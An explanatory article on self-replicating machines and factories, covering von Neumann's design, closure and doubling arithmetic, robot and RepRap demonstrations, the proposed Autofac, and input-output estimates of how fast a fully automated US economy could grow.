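# Self-replicating machines: rapid industrial growth, dominance in space, and whether either needs superintelligent AI

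## What is a self-replicating machine?

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, is a machine or group of machines that can build a working copy of itself from materials in its surroundings. The copy can then do the same, so the stock of machines multiplies for as long as energy and materials last. The idea attracts interest mostly because of how fast the stock could grow. If it doubles every year, it is about a thousand times larger after ten years. Some writers think such growth could multiply world industry within years, or give whoever starts first lasting control of the Earth or the solar system.

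Industry already replicates itself in a loose sense. Steelworks supply metal for machine tools, the machine tools cut parts for new steelworks, and people do the work that machines cannot. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, described an industrialised nation as a self-replicating "organism" of humans and machines. Such a system doubles in about 23 years if it grows 3% a year. A full replicator would need little or no human labour, so the supply of workers would no longer limit how fast it replicates.

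### Von Neumann's scheme

People have long doubted that a machine could copy itself, and the NASA report collects their objections. One is that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. For example, an assembly line makes cars, but cars can't make an assembly line. Another is that a machine would need a description of itself to copy itself, and because that description is part of the machine, it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

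The mathematician John von Neumann answered both in a 1948 lecture, *General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He imagined a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of elementary parts float in large numbers. Into it he put a machine with three components. The constructor, A, takes a coded description of any object that the parts can form, collects the parts and builds the object. The copier, B, duplicates any description it is given. The controller, C, switches the other two on and off. Von Neumann called the three together D and inserted a description of D into D. The machine then runs as follows.

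1. C starts A, which follows the description and builds a second D. The new D has an empty slot where a description should go.
2. C starts B, which duplicates the description.
3. C puts the duplicate into the empty slot and releases the new machine, which is now identical to the old one.

The description avoids an infinite regress because it covers only D, not itself. The machine gives its offspring a copy of the description, and copying it doesn't require a further description. The machine therefore uses the same description both as instructions to follow and as a pattern to copy without interpreting it. The design process isn't circular either, because the engineer finishes D before writing its description. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the subject, compares the result to a Lego kit whose instruction manual is also built from Lego.

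Von Neumann partly accepted the worry about complexity. He thought that machines below some threshold of complexity can probably build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so, because the extra complexity comes from a longer description. This use of descriptions also makes the machine useful, because if D is given a description of itself plus some other device F, it builds both a copy of itself and an F. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, point out that biologists later found much the same arrangement in living cells, where ribosomes build, an enzyme called DNA polymerase copies, and the cell both translates and duplicates its DNA. They add that the correspondence is incomplete.

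Von Neumann's scheme leaves out nearly all of the engineering. It assumes that ready-made parts are readily available. *From Idea to Reality* notes that he did not deal with fuel and energy, and that the basic machine cannot maintain itself. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he regarded replication alone as trivial, since crystals also replicate, and wanted to work out the logic of machines that could evolve through inherited changes in their descriptions.

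How impressive a replicator is therefore depends on what its surroundings supply. NASA gives the example of a row of industrial robots, each complete except for one fuse. The first robot plugs a fuse into its neighbour, which makes a second working robot. A machine that could copy itself out of a hot gas of mixed atoms would be at the opposite extreme. The NASA team proposed measuring the difficulty of replication by the length of the shortest program that can carry it out. They estimated about a million bits for a version of von Neumann's machine on a grid of simple cells, and no more than about a trillion for a factory that starts from raw lunar soil.

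### One machine or a whole factory

Von Neumann's machine is a single unit that makes another unit, and this is still the popular picture of self-replication. Freitas and Merkle call it unit replication and contrast it with unit growth, or the factory model. In the factory model, no machine can copy itself, but a group of specialized machines (diggers, furnaces, lathes, assembly robots) can together make every component of every machine in the group, so the factory as a whole grows.

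Most recent authors use the term for a factory rather than a single robot. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, says that individual robots probably won't be able to replicate themselves. It predicts sets of factories that make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) counts what each robot adds to robot-making capacity "through the whole robot-operated industrial network".

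A self-replicating factory is more practical than a lone replicator, which would have to carry every industrial process inside itself. Many processes work badly below a certain size. Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on work from the NASA summer study, cite an estimate that the smallest practical plant for one kind of chemical treatment of lunar soil would weigh about a tonne. A factory can share a few such plants among all its machines. It can also start with existing equipment and have people do the remaining work until machines replace them. The factory becomes self-replicating gradually, as a smaller share of the work needs outside help.

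### Closure

Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of parts, materials, energy and instructions that a replicating system provides for itself. The system has to import the rest.

A system has materials closure if it can extract and refine everything it is made of from its surroundings. It has parts closure if it can make all of its own components, down to the last bearing. Energy closure means that it can generate enough power, in the right form, for these processes, and information closure means that it can direct them without help. A lunar factory that people on Earth control remotely (teleoperation) lacks information closure, though it could still double its hardware. Freitas and Zachary add that a system that can make every part may still fail because it cannot make enough of them or make them fast enough.

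Parts closure also faces a practical regress. To fill a gap in the parts list, the designer adds a machine, which has parts of its own. Suppose each part on the list requires adding *r* more, on average. The full list is then the original list multiplied by 1 + *r* + *r*² + …. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit and the design never closes. If *r* is less than 1, the sum is 1/(1 − *r*), so with *r* = 0.9 an initial list of 1,000 parts grows to 10,000. The world's industry evidently does close, since its machines all come from other machines (with human help). Freitas and Zachary wrote in 1981 that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

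Full closure may not be worth pursuing, because the last few percent can require much more raw material. Freitas and Zachary compared how much lunar soil a factory would have to process per kilogram of new machinery. A design that used only 18 chemical elements needed 45 kilograms of soil for full materials closure, while one that used the 84 elements of American industry needed almost 3,000. All the mixes they tried passed 90% closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms. They therefore suggested importing the last few percent as "vitamin parts", which would be light but hard to make, such as microelectronics and precision instruments. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had found 90 to 96% closure attainable.

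A system that makes 95 percent of its parts by weight can grow only as much as its supply of the remaining 5 percent allows. Each imported tonne supports 20 tonnes of plant, so every time the plant doubles, the total it has imported doubles too. A 100-tonne seed (the first set of machines, from which all later ones grow) would reach about 100 million tonnes after twenty doublings, and 5 million of those would have been imported. A percentage by weight also doesn't show which parts are missing. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) requires each class of component to meet its own condition, because surplus steel cannot replace missing actuators or electronics.

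### Doubling, and where it stops

If a stock of machines grows at a constant rate *g*, its doubling time is 0.693/*g*, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Ten doublings multiply the stock by 1,024, and twenty by a little over a million.

*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* gives a formula for *g* in a production network. Each year the network can make new equipment equal to a fraction *u* of its existing stock. The owners reinvest a share *β* of that output, and a fraction *δ* of the existing stock wears out, so *g* = *βu* − *δ*. For example, a network that could make 60% of its own stock each year, reinvests half of that output and loses 10% of its stock to wear grows at 20% a year and doubles in about three and a half years. If it reinvests everything, it grows at 50% a year and doubles in under a year and a half. This upper limit, with all output reinvested, is called the von Neumann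 growth rate, after the same mathematician's separate work on economic growth.

Knowing that a system "replicates in a year" is not enough to calculate how fast it grows, because growth also depends on how the machines divide the work. If each machine builds its copies alone, and every copy must be complete before it starts work, one seed becomes 1,024 machines in ten years. Freitas and Zachary also considered machines that all work together on one copy at a time. The first copy takes a year, the second half a year, and the third a third of a year. By their formula, there are more than 12,000 machines after ten years, even though each machine works no faster than in the first case.

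Exponential growth ends abruptly when some input runs out. A system that doubles every year and already uses 1% of the energy within its reach has less than seven years of doubling left. Room to build can run out sooner. Freitas and Zachary cite a calculation for identical units packed on a flat surface, in which the inner units soon have no free side to build on. Only the rim can then expand, and growth drops from exponential to quadratic. Freitas and Zachary thought that transport routes to the interior would avoid this slowdown, at least until the size of the site became the limit.

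### From 1948 to 2026

Von Neumann died in 1957 before finishing the grid version of his machine. According to *From Idea to Reality*, nobody ran it on a computer until 1995, and then in a slightly simplified form. Meanwhile, others had turned to physical machines. Freitas and Merkle recount that by the late 1970s popular writers regularly discussed self-replicating robots, and that the idea had some harsh critics. A 1980 NASA study sketched a lunar factory that would grow from a 100-ton seed. K. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) applied the idea at the molecular scale, proposing what is now called atomically precise manufacturing, in which very small machines place atoms or molecules exactly. Freitas and Merkle surveyed the field in a 2004 book.

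NASA's team expected people to keep many factory jobs on Earth for a long time, for economic reasons, and saw the main use of fully automatic replication in places without workers. The recent revival of interest, in papers from 2025 and 2026, is motivated by the possibility that AI will replace human labour on Earth too. The models in these papers are still tentative. Forethought calls its paper a rough research note, and *When will androids outnumber humans?* acknowledges that nobody has yet measured how the replication rate in its equations depends on the number of robots.

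### Growth, dominance and AI

Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for very fast growth of physical production once machines can build more machines with little or no human labour. It tentatively estimates that the first doublings of the robot stock would each take around a year, and expects later ones to be faster as robots become cheaper to make. It also warns that a country with a lead in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage over the rest of the world. The extreme case is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others if it chooses.

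Such arguments refer to two levels of AI. Human-level AI, or AGI, can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do, including directing robots. Superintelligence is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions of AGI vary in ways that matter for industry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines it as outperforming 90% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and a system could meet that definition without being able to run a robot in a foundry.

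The prediction that AI will arrive, factories will multiply and the leader will take over combines three claims, any of which could be true while another is false. Whether replicating industry could grow fast depends on closure, doubling times and inputs. Whether fast growth would bring dominance also depends on rivals. Two countries that double at the same pace keep the same ratio of strength, and the one behind may be able to buy the technology or attack the factories. Whether the factories need AI is a separate question. Freitas and Zachary pointed out in 1981 that workers on Earth could steer a lunar factory by remote control, or that people could live inside it and help it reproduce. Neither arrangement needs a machine that thinks, but both would make the factory's growth depend on the number of people available to run it.

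## Has any machine made a full copy of itself?

No machine has yet built a full copy of itself from raw materials. Several robots have assembled working copies of themselves, but only from modules that people had made and put within reach. A 3D printer has printed many of its own parts, which people then assembled. Industry as a whole makes all its own machines, but with a lot of human labour.

Most of the demonstrations therefore cover only the last step of manufacturing. If every module arrives with its motor and chips already inside, the robots can multiply only as fast as another factory makes modules.

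### Robots that assemble ready-made modules

The earliest physical replicators had no motors or electronics. Lionel Penrose and his son Roger made some out of plywood in the 1950s, according to *Self-Replicating Machines in Continuous Space with Virtual Physics*. A Cornell University news release, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), describes wooden tiles that tumble into a new arrangement when someone shoves them. The tiles are ready-made, and the shove supplies the energy.

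The roboticist Gregory Chirikjian and his colleagues used actual robots, at first with Lego parts. *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (2017) describes two early prototypes. A person drove the first by remote control while it assembled a replica of itself, using several fixtures in the assembly area. The second could not copy itself directly and had to build intermediate machines of a different kind. Later robots from the group worked without a driver, and one assembled its copy from seven subsystems.

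The best-known demonstration is a stack of four plastic cubes from Hod Lipson's laboratory at Cornell, which Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams described in *Self-reproducing machines* (2005). Each cube is about ten centimetres across and has two halves that swivel against each other along a diagonal, so the stack can bend. Electromagnets on the faces let the cubes grip and release one another. To copy itself, the stack bends over and sets its top cube on the table. The remaining three cubes then fetch new cubes from two feeding points and add them to the first. A stack can't reach over another stack of its own height, so the half-built copy has to move to help finish itself. Copying takes about two and a half minutes.

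The cubes needed no operator, but people kept refilling the feeding points, and the cubes drew power through contacts in the table. Each cube came with a microprocessor, a motor and electromagnets already inside, Weiss reported in *Science News*. The cubes replicated well on the table that powered them, and Lipson drew a comparison with rabbits, which replicate well in a forest, poorly in a desert and not at all in deep space.

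*Evolution of Things* (2011) separated two problems that are easy to confuse in these experiments. Robots can assemble copies of themselves if they have a reserve of basic modules, but the paper described making more of the modules as unsolved "even in principle".

Newer robots have improved the assembly but still start from finished modules. An earlier design from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had magnetic joints that were too weak for one robot to build another. In *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*, a 2024 conference paper, Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld replaced the magnets with solder that the modules can melt and resolidify, which takes about six minutes a joint. Their robot is an arm of eight modules (two grippers, two wrists and four elbows) that walks on its grippers. It stacked eight more modules into a second robot, and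 the two then built a small beam together. A person fed in every module by hand, and a central computer planned the movements. In separate walking tests the robot failed 7.1% of the time, mostly because it couldn't detect a missed step. At that rate, if failures are independent, it would complete twenty steps in a row less than a quarter of the time.

The most recent demonstration comes from Lipson's current laboratory at Columbia University. In *Robotic Budding*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built robots from a single type of folding module, which has its own battery, controller, two motors and magnets. Five modules make a robot called a "seal", and three make a "trilobite". An operator steered a seal to dock with five loose modules, one after another. The new modules folded into a second seal, and the two robots twisted apart. The trilobite did the same with three modules.

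This goes beyond the 2005 cubes because the spare modules lay scattered instead of sitting at fixed feeding points. It is also a step back, because a person made every decision about where the robot went and judged by eye whether a module had attached. Zhang and colleagues report one success for each body shape and have not yet tested whether the offspring can make a third robot.

### Frog cells that gather other cells

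The "xenobots" of 2021 are unusual because they are made of living tissue. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, took stem cells from frog embryos and let them clump into balls of about 3,000 cells, which grow beating hairs and swim. The researchers put twelve balls into a dish with some 60,000 loose stem cells, and the swimming balls pushed some of the loose cells into piles. A pile of at least 50 cells could develop into a new swimming ball over five days. The swimmers were necessary, because no offspring formed when the researchers left loose cells in a dish without them.

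The process stopped after one generation in four of five trials and after two in the fifth, with fewer and smaller offspring each time. The team then ran an evolutionary algorithm in simulation to look for a better body shape. The search produced a C-shape, which raised the maximum to four generations. But people had to sculpt the C-shaped bodies by hand, and those bodies produced ordinary balls, which lacked the improved shape. People also moved each generation to a new dish with fresh cells.

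The frog stem cells used as feedstock did much of the construction themselves. Each cell already contains its own energy store and can stick to its neighbours and grow the hairs that make the offspring swim. The experiment shows that replication can start without anyone designing it, but it offers little guidance on how to make a lathe or a motor.

### A printer that prints its own parts

The RepRap project attempted some of the manufacturing as well. Its open-source 3D printer builds objects, including many of its own components, from layers of melted plastic. Sells used one to make a set of its own parts and assembled them into a working copy, as described in the doctoral thesis *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*. According to the project's website, the printer can make 70% of its parts. The project expects later versions to make their own circuitry, but not their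 electronic chips.

Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) estimated in *RepRap* that there were about 4,500 of the machines after two and a half years. Starting from one printer, that is twelve doublings, or one every two and a half months. This rate doesn't measure the speed of self-replication, because people assembled the printers and bought the parts that weren't printed, and many of the machines may not have come from another RepRap. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016), written by an admirer of the project, says that only a tiny fraction of owners ever print another printer, because a mass-produced one costs less.

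### What imported parts do to growth

If the supply of imported parts is fixed, growth stops being exponential. Take a machine that weighs 100 kilograms and has 95% closure by weight, so that each copy needs 5 kilograms of imports. If 50 kilograms of these parts arrive each year, the machines can make at most ten copies a year, however many of them there are. In general,

copies per year = imports per year ÷ (weight of one machine × (1 − closure)).

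Suppose each machine could copy itself once a year if it had enough imported parts. The stock would grow from 1 to 16 in the first four years, before imports limited growth. In the fifth year the 16 machines would need 80 kilograms of parts, but only 50 would arrive, enough for ten copies. From then on the stock would grow by ten machines a year. After twenty years there would be 176 machines, compared with about a million if imports were unlimited.

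Better closure makes the number of machines grow faster, but the growth is still linear. At 99% closure the same 50 kilograms would support 50 copies a year, and at RepRap's 70% (if that were a share of weight) fewer than two. If each machine lasts ten years, the total in the 95% case levels off at about 100, because by then ten machines wear out each year and the ten new ones only replace them.

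The machines might earn enough to pay for more parts, but once they have used up their suppliers' spare capacity, their number can keep doubling every month only if the suppliers' capacity grows at the same rate.

### The parts that are hardest to make

In 1980 William Bradley, a consultant to NASA, examined whether an ordinary machine shop could copy itself. Freitas and Merkle reprint much of his report. His test was parts closure, which means that the shop can make every part of its own machines. A shop that passed could replicate, given raw materials, energy and people to run it. He thought that a shop with lathes, drills, milling machines and presses could pass, and hobbyists have built lathes, drill presses and milling machines with simpler tools. But he listed some things that would probably have to come from outside, such as electric motors or drive belts, abrasives, furnace heating,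 a source of power and steel stock. Replacing the operators with robots would add computer chips and large memories to the list.

Chips are the hardest of these to make. They require an extremely clean environment and equipment far more precise than any machine tool. Even chips of 1980s quality, which might be good enough to run a simple robot, require a couple of dozen exotic and very pure chemicals, so a designer who wants to make chips locally has to add a chemical industry.

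Motors are also hard to make in a general-purpose shop. The core of an electric motor is usually a stack of thin steel plates, insulated from each other to reduce the energy lost to stray currents. Factories stamp these plates out in large numbers. A general-purpose shop could mill each one from sheet metal, but this would take a very long time, wear out many tools and turn much of the steel into oily scrap. Motors with permanent magnets also need special alloys for the magnets and a powerful coil to magnetise them.

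Ball bearings need hard, smooth and almost perfectly round balls, and making them takes a special grinder and careful heat treatment. Cutting tools have to be harder than the metal they cut, and they have to be accurate. If each shop made slightly worse tools than its own for the next shop, later copies eventually couldn't make tools at all. Between about 1750 and 1840, toolmakers worked out how to make precise tools with less precise ones, and a replicating shop would have to apply such methods in every generation.

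Chips and most precision parts are the kind of "vitamin parts" that Freitas and Zachary suggested importing. Importing them is convenient for the first hundred machines, but the need for imports becomes a constraint when there are a hundred million.

### The Autofac

In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), the engineer Carl Feynman proposes what he calls an Autofac, a metal shed of about one cubic metre that would weigh about 50 kilograms and contain most of the equipment of a machine shop. He has not built one, and expects that doing so would take many years.

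The shed would hold a two-armed robot 30 centimetres tall, a computer-controlled mill and lathe, and a tool grinder that can also make ball bearings. It would also hold a press, a set of precision hand tools, and equipment for winding motors, rolling screw threads, drawing wire, rolling sheet metal and heat-treating steel. The Autofac would draw 3 kilowatts around the clock, and a data centre would run most of its software over a wireless link. When it wasn't copying itself, it would make small metal parts to order, which is already a business.

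To start a copy, someone puts a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts through a door at one end of the Autofac. The Autofac builds an empty shed against its other door and spends about a month filling it with machines. This produces a second Autofac and a can of scrap metal and used lubricant. Each Autofac should be able to make at least seven copies before it wears out.

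Feynman derives the time from human labour. He estimates from the weight and price of machine tools that a machinist would need about a year to build another machine shop, and one professional machinist he asked agreed. He then adjusts this figure for the Autofac. Its tools are a fifth of the normal size, so if they move at the normal speed, they finish each job in a fifth of the time. The machine runs continuously, which divides the time by another four. The robot is clumsier than a person, so he doubles the time. One year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

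At that pace, one Autofac becomes about a thousand in a year and a billion in three. The estimate is rough, and small errors in it greatly change the result. By the same reasoning, full-sized tools would take 25 weeks to copy themselves, and one shop would become only four in a year. The factor for clumsiness is a guess. Feynman also says the total may be too low if he has overlooked a specialised machine that saves toolmakers a lot of labour.

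By weight, the inputs would be 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including copper wire, insulation, grinding wheels and all the electronics. For a 60-kilogram package, that is about 55 kilograms of steel, 3.6 of lubricant and cutting fluid, and 1.2 of the rest. He took these proportions from the American economy as a whole, so they are weak evidence about this machine. It has far more motors, sensors and controllers per kilogram than the economy, which includes many bridges and pipes.

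Feynman would put the first Autofac on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, which is windy, nearly empty and has iron ore. During the first year, people would ship in electricity, steel and parts. A thousand Autofacs would then build windmills and a steel mill, which he guesses could supply 15,000 of them. After that, each new Autofac would need only a "starter pack" of non-steel parts weighing about a kilogram, though by his own percentages lubricant would add more than three kilograms. He calculates that two years and a billion starter packs later, the Autofacs would amount to about a third of the Earth's industrial capacity. He suggests using them to take carbon out of the air, to pump seawater onto land and freeze it so that sea level falls, or to make anything that is mostly steel.

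### Objections to the Autofac

Several readers of the proposal who had machining experience raised engineering problems, and Feynman could answer some of them fairly well. One reader pointed out that modern shops cut steel with carbide bits, which wear out and cost a lot. Feynman replied that shops used to cut steel with hardened steel, and that an Autofac could soften a worn tool, recut it and harden it again. Others thought he would need many different alloys, but he guessed that about six would do. He answered the worry that each generation would be less accurate than the last with the history of toolmaking described above.

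Another objection was that simpler materials would make the system less efficient. Manufacturers choose plastic casings and specialised alloys because they are cheaper for the job, and large plants save energy by passing hot metal directly between processes. An Autofac that replaces all this with small steel parts would waste time, energy and material. Feynman accepted some waste. He thought speed of replication mattered most, as long as the output was worth more than the inputs. He calculated that a 50-kilogram Autofac that doubles every five weeks would overtake a 6,250-kilogram robotic machine shop within a year, even in total weight. This holds if the Autofac can double that quickly and the inputs keep coming.

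The proposal's weakest point is its inputs. Readers noted that an Autofac can't make its chips, camera sensors or motor controllers, and one thought Feynman had badly underestimated how much of the effort goes into the starter pack. Feynman agreed that the pack's contents are worth far more per kilogram than steel. He never claimed that the Autofac would make them, and he hopes their price will fall as production grows. But the closure arithmetic applies here too. If electronics firms could supply ten million starter packs a year, or about a million per five-week doubling, exponential growth would end at around a million Autofacs, a little under two years after the first. For the number of Autofacs to reach a billion by doubling, suppliers would have to deliver half a billion packs in the last five weeks.

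Several readers didn't see imports as a flaw. One argued that buying the most complex components will make sense until the Autofacs can make computers without using most of their capacity. Others proposed a larger and more varied system, with separate machines for digging ore, smelting iron, growing algae for plastics and lubricants, and putting up wind turbines. Chip factories might follow once the system was as large as a national economy.

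Feynman holds that the smallest technological system that can physically reproduce itself is the entire economy. A reader replied that an economy without pianos, piano makers and piano teachers would still reproduce itself. One can keep removing products to see how small the system gets. This approach seems better for a system meant to grow very large, because it keeps the efficient big plants and drops only what the system can do without. But it requires a far larger investment before the first copy.

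### Industry copies itself with human labour

Parts of industry already come close to the factory model. In January 1981 the Japanese company Fanuc opened a $38 million plant where robots made other robots, with nobody present for one or two of every three shifts. According to Freitas and Merkle, the plant failed economically and eventually closed. Fanuc tried again in 1998 with a two-armed robot that uses a camera system and force sensors to assemble other robots. Freitas and Merkle call the robots in this later effort effectively self-replicating, given parts, although the two-armed robot they describe builds robots smaller than itself.

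People still did much of the work around such lines when Freitas and Merkle surveyed them in 2004. Robots placed electronic components and welded car bodies, while workers routed most of the wiring, fitted sensors, maintained the machines and dealt with breakdowns. Even where a production line ran by itself, engineers had to design and debug it for its particular product.

Bradley's report suggests developing a full replicator from a staffed workshop rather than from a small box. He had visited a company in Muncy, Pennsylvania, that had its own machine shop, woodworking shop, foundry and toolmaking shop, and he thought that with human help the complex could duplicate all of itself except possibly the foundry. Under his plan, people would run such a shop until it had made a working copy of itself. Mobile robots, built mostly by the shop, would then replace them, though the chips would still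 come from outside.

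## How fast could automated industry double with today's machines?

If machines could do all the work that people now do, industry could probably double in one to two years with the kinds of equipment it already uses. Several estimates from 2025 and 2026 agree on this, though they share some of their data and assumptions. They assume industry never runs out of workers, and they treat the whole industrial economy as the replicator, so none of them depends on a compact one like the Autofac.

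The most detailed estimate comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder calculated the von Neumann growth rate of the US economy, which is the fastest it could grow if all its output were reinvested.

### An economy with two industries

An imaginary economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. One industry makes machines and the other makes steel. Each new machine takes 0.4 units of steel. The machine industry needs 1 machine for every machine it makes per year, and the steel industry needs 1.5 machines for every unit of steel it makes per year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

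To make one machine a year, this economy needs 1 machine in the machine industry and 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 machines in the steel industry, or 1.6 in total. If the stock of machines grows at a rate *g*, the economy has to make (*g* + 0.1) × 1.6 new machines a year to cover both growth and wear. It makes exactly one, so

(*g* + 0.1) × 1.6 = 1.

This gives *g* = 0.525 a year, and a doubling time of 0.693/0.525, or 1.3 years. The steel industry makes no machines, but leaving it out would give a growth rate of 0.9 a year and a doubling time of nine months. An estimate based on one factory can overstate growth in the same way if it leaves out the factory's suppliers.

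### The US economy with 398 industries

Binder did the same calculation for 398 industries with US government data for 2017. Input-output tables show what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Other tables list each industry's equipment and structures and how fast they wear out, typically 10 to 20% a year for equipment and 2 to 4% for structures. Binder added roads, water systems and public power utilities because private industry depends on them, which raised the total capital stock from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion.

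With this many industries, the single equation becomes a matrix equation:

*x* = *Mx* + *Wx* + *gKx*.

Here *x* is a list of every industry's yearly output. For each dollar of an industry's output, *M* gives the materials and services it uses up, *W* the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and *K* the equipment and buildings it ties up. The equation requires each industry to make exactly enough for current production, replacement and growth, with nothing left for consumption or export. In the two-industry example, the only nonzero entry in *M* is 0.4, the nonzero entries in *K* are 1 and 1.5, and *W* is a tenth of *K*.

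Only one value of *g*, the von Neumann growth rate, gives the equation a solution in which every industry's output is positive. This follows from the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result in matrix algebra. The solution also shows the mix of industries that can sustain this rate.

In that mix, construction rises from today's 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Binder explains in the second part of his series that the US could not switch to this mix at once because it makes too little machinery and metal. His growth rates therefore apply after the switch, which he expects to take several years.

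If labour were free and plants kept their present hours, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.61 a year and double in 1.1 years. The real US economy has the same machines but grows far more slowly. In a later essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder points out that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. They have little reason to build many more factories, because there would be no workers to staff them.

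### Longer working hours

Many machines now stand idle at night and at weekends. If they ran for longer, the economy would need less equipment for the same output, though each unit of output would still take as much steel and electricity.

At Binder's "emergency" level of utilisation, every plant runs day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation, but still stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. With free labour, the growth rate is then 0.85. If every plant ran all 168 hours of the week, it would be 1.38. Construction firms would gain a lot from longer hours, because they now work about 40 hours a week. Binder thinks a robot economy would fall between these two levels, since robots could do maintenance faster than people but could not eliminate it.

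These figures assume that machines wear out at the same rate however hard they work. If wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would be about 2.5 percentage points lower at emergency utilisation and 9 points lower at 168 hours.

Binder then added the costs that free labour leaves out. The table gives the growth rate per year after each addition.

| | Present hours | Emergency utilisation | 168 hours a week |
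|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Plus twice as much capital in mining, oil and gas | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Plus construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| *Doubling time with all output reinvested* | *1.5 years* | *1.2 years* | *9 months* |
| With some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| *Doubling time with consumption* | *3 years* | *2.2 years* | *1.2 years* |

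### Robots and computing

To replace workers, the economy has to build robots and computers. Binder added one industry that makes robot bodies and another that operates data centres, which would run the AI that controls the robots.

He assumed that a humanoid robot costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers, because it can work around the clock. By his account, humanoids currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but manufacturers make them in small numbers, from parts similar to those of cars. For computing, he used Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that a thousand trillion calculations a second would plausibly match a human brain. On that basis, a server with eight AI chips could replace about 130 workers and would cost $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply.

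At emergency utilisation, these costs lower the growth rate only from 0.85 to 0.79. Robots and data centres would make up about 2% of the economy's output, so their price matters much less than the price of buildings and machinery. If robot bodies and computing both cost ten times as much, the rate would be 0.46, and the economy would double in a year and a half. Computing could cost even more than that, because Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude, but the cost of running AI at any given level of ability has been falling fast.

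### Ore and fuel

As the economy grows, miners have to use poorer deposits. Copper is probably the most important constraint among the metals. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today, and each time the grade halves, miners have to process twice as much rock per tonne of metal. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the stock of machines and buildings would require mining roughly that amount again.

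Binder estimates that copper mines would then need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne as they do now. For an economy ten times the present size, they would need about 3.3 times as much, and the ore grade would have fallen to about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock minerals instead of forming separate grains that a plant can sort from crushed rock, and extracting the copper could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

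But worse ores would hardly affect the growth rate. A fast-growing economy would consist largely of steel, and the best iron ores are only about twice as rich as the worst. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, though this requires thicker cables and somewhat larger motors. Binder estimates that worse metal ores would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year, and thinks even that is too high because manufacturers would switch materials.

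Oil is a bigger problem, since people have already extracted about half of what is recoverable. Binder estimates that doubling the capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the oil burned in the process, and about 1,500 billion remain. An economy five times the present size would need more than the remaining oil. Natural gas would last longer, and coal much longer, but burning so much coal would be catastrophic for the climate.

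An economy could avoid these limits by running on electricity, but it would grow more slowly. If nuclear power replaced all fossil fuels at the costs projected for 2030, Binder's growth rate at emergency utilisation would fall from 0.79 to 0.50. With solar power and four hours of battery storage instead, it would fall to 0.45. Four hours of storage wouldn't last through the night, so factories running around the clock on solar power would need more batteries, which would slow growth further.

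The table's figure of 0.59 therefore looks too high for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. Binder accounts for both poorer ores and the switch to renewable energy by doubling the capital needed in mining, oil and gas, which lowers the rate only to 0.70. His own model of an electric economy gives a rate of 0.45 to 0.50, before accounting for construction lags. With lags, the rate would be roughly 0.4, and the economy would double in about a year and three quarters. Binder's later essay puts the doubling time of an electrified economy "closer to two years than one".

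### Construction lags

Equipment produces nothing while it is on a ship or in a half-built factory. In the two-industry example, suppose each machine starts work six months after it leaves the factory. Output grows by a factor of *e*^(0.5*g*) in six months, so the machines that start work today come from a time when output was smaller by that factor. The equation becomes

(*g* + 0.1) × 1.6 × *e*^(0.5*g*) = 1,

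and *g* falls from 0.525 to about 0.41. The doubling time rises from 1.3 years to 1.7.

The same lag reduces a fast growth rate much more than a slow one. If both industries needed only a tenth as many machines, the economy would grow at a rate of 6.15 per year without the lag but only about 2.1 with it. At such speeds, installing machines sooner would help more than making them more productive.

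For the US economy, Binder assumed an average lag of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. A six-month average lag corresponds to about a year of construction, because the first materials are tied up for the whole year and the last for almost no time. This isn't especially optimistic, since most factories take one to two years to build and Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. The lags lower the growth rate at emergency utilisation from 0.70 to 0.59.

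If buildings took much longer, say four years with an average lag of two, that delay alone would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49 a year. Using only two lags for the whole economy seems to make little difference, though it is crude. In the third part of his series, Binder gave each industry its own lag and got 0.68 a year, compared with 0.63 for the simpler method.

### Consumption

So far, the economy has reinvested everything. But people would want some of the output.

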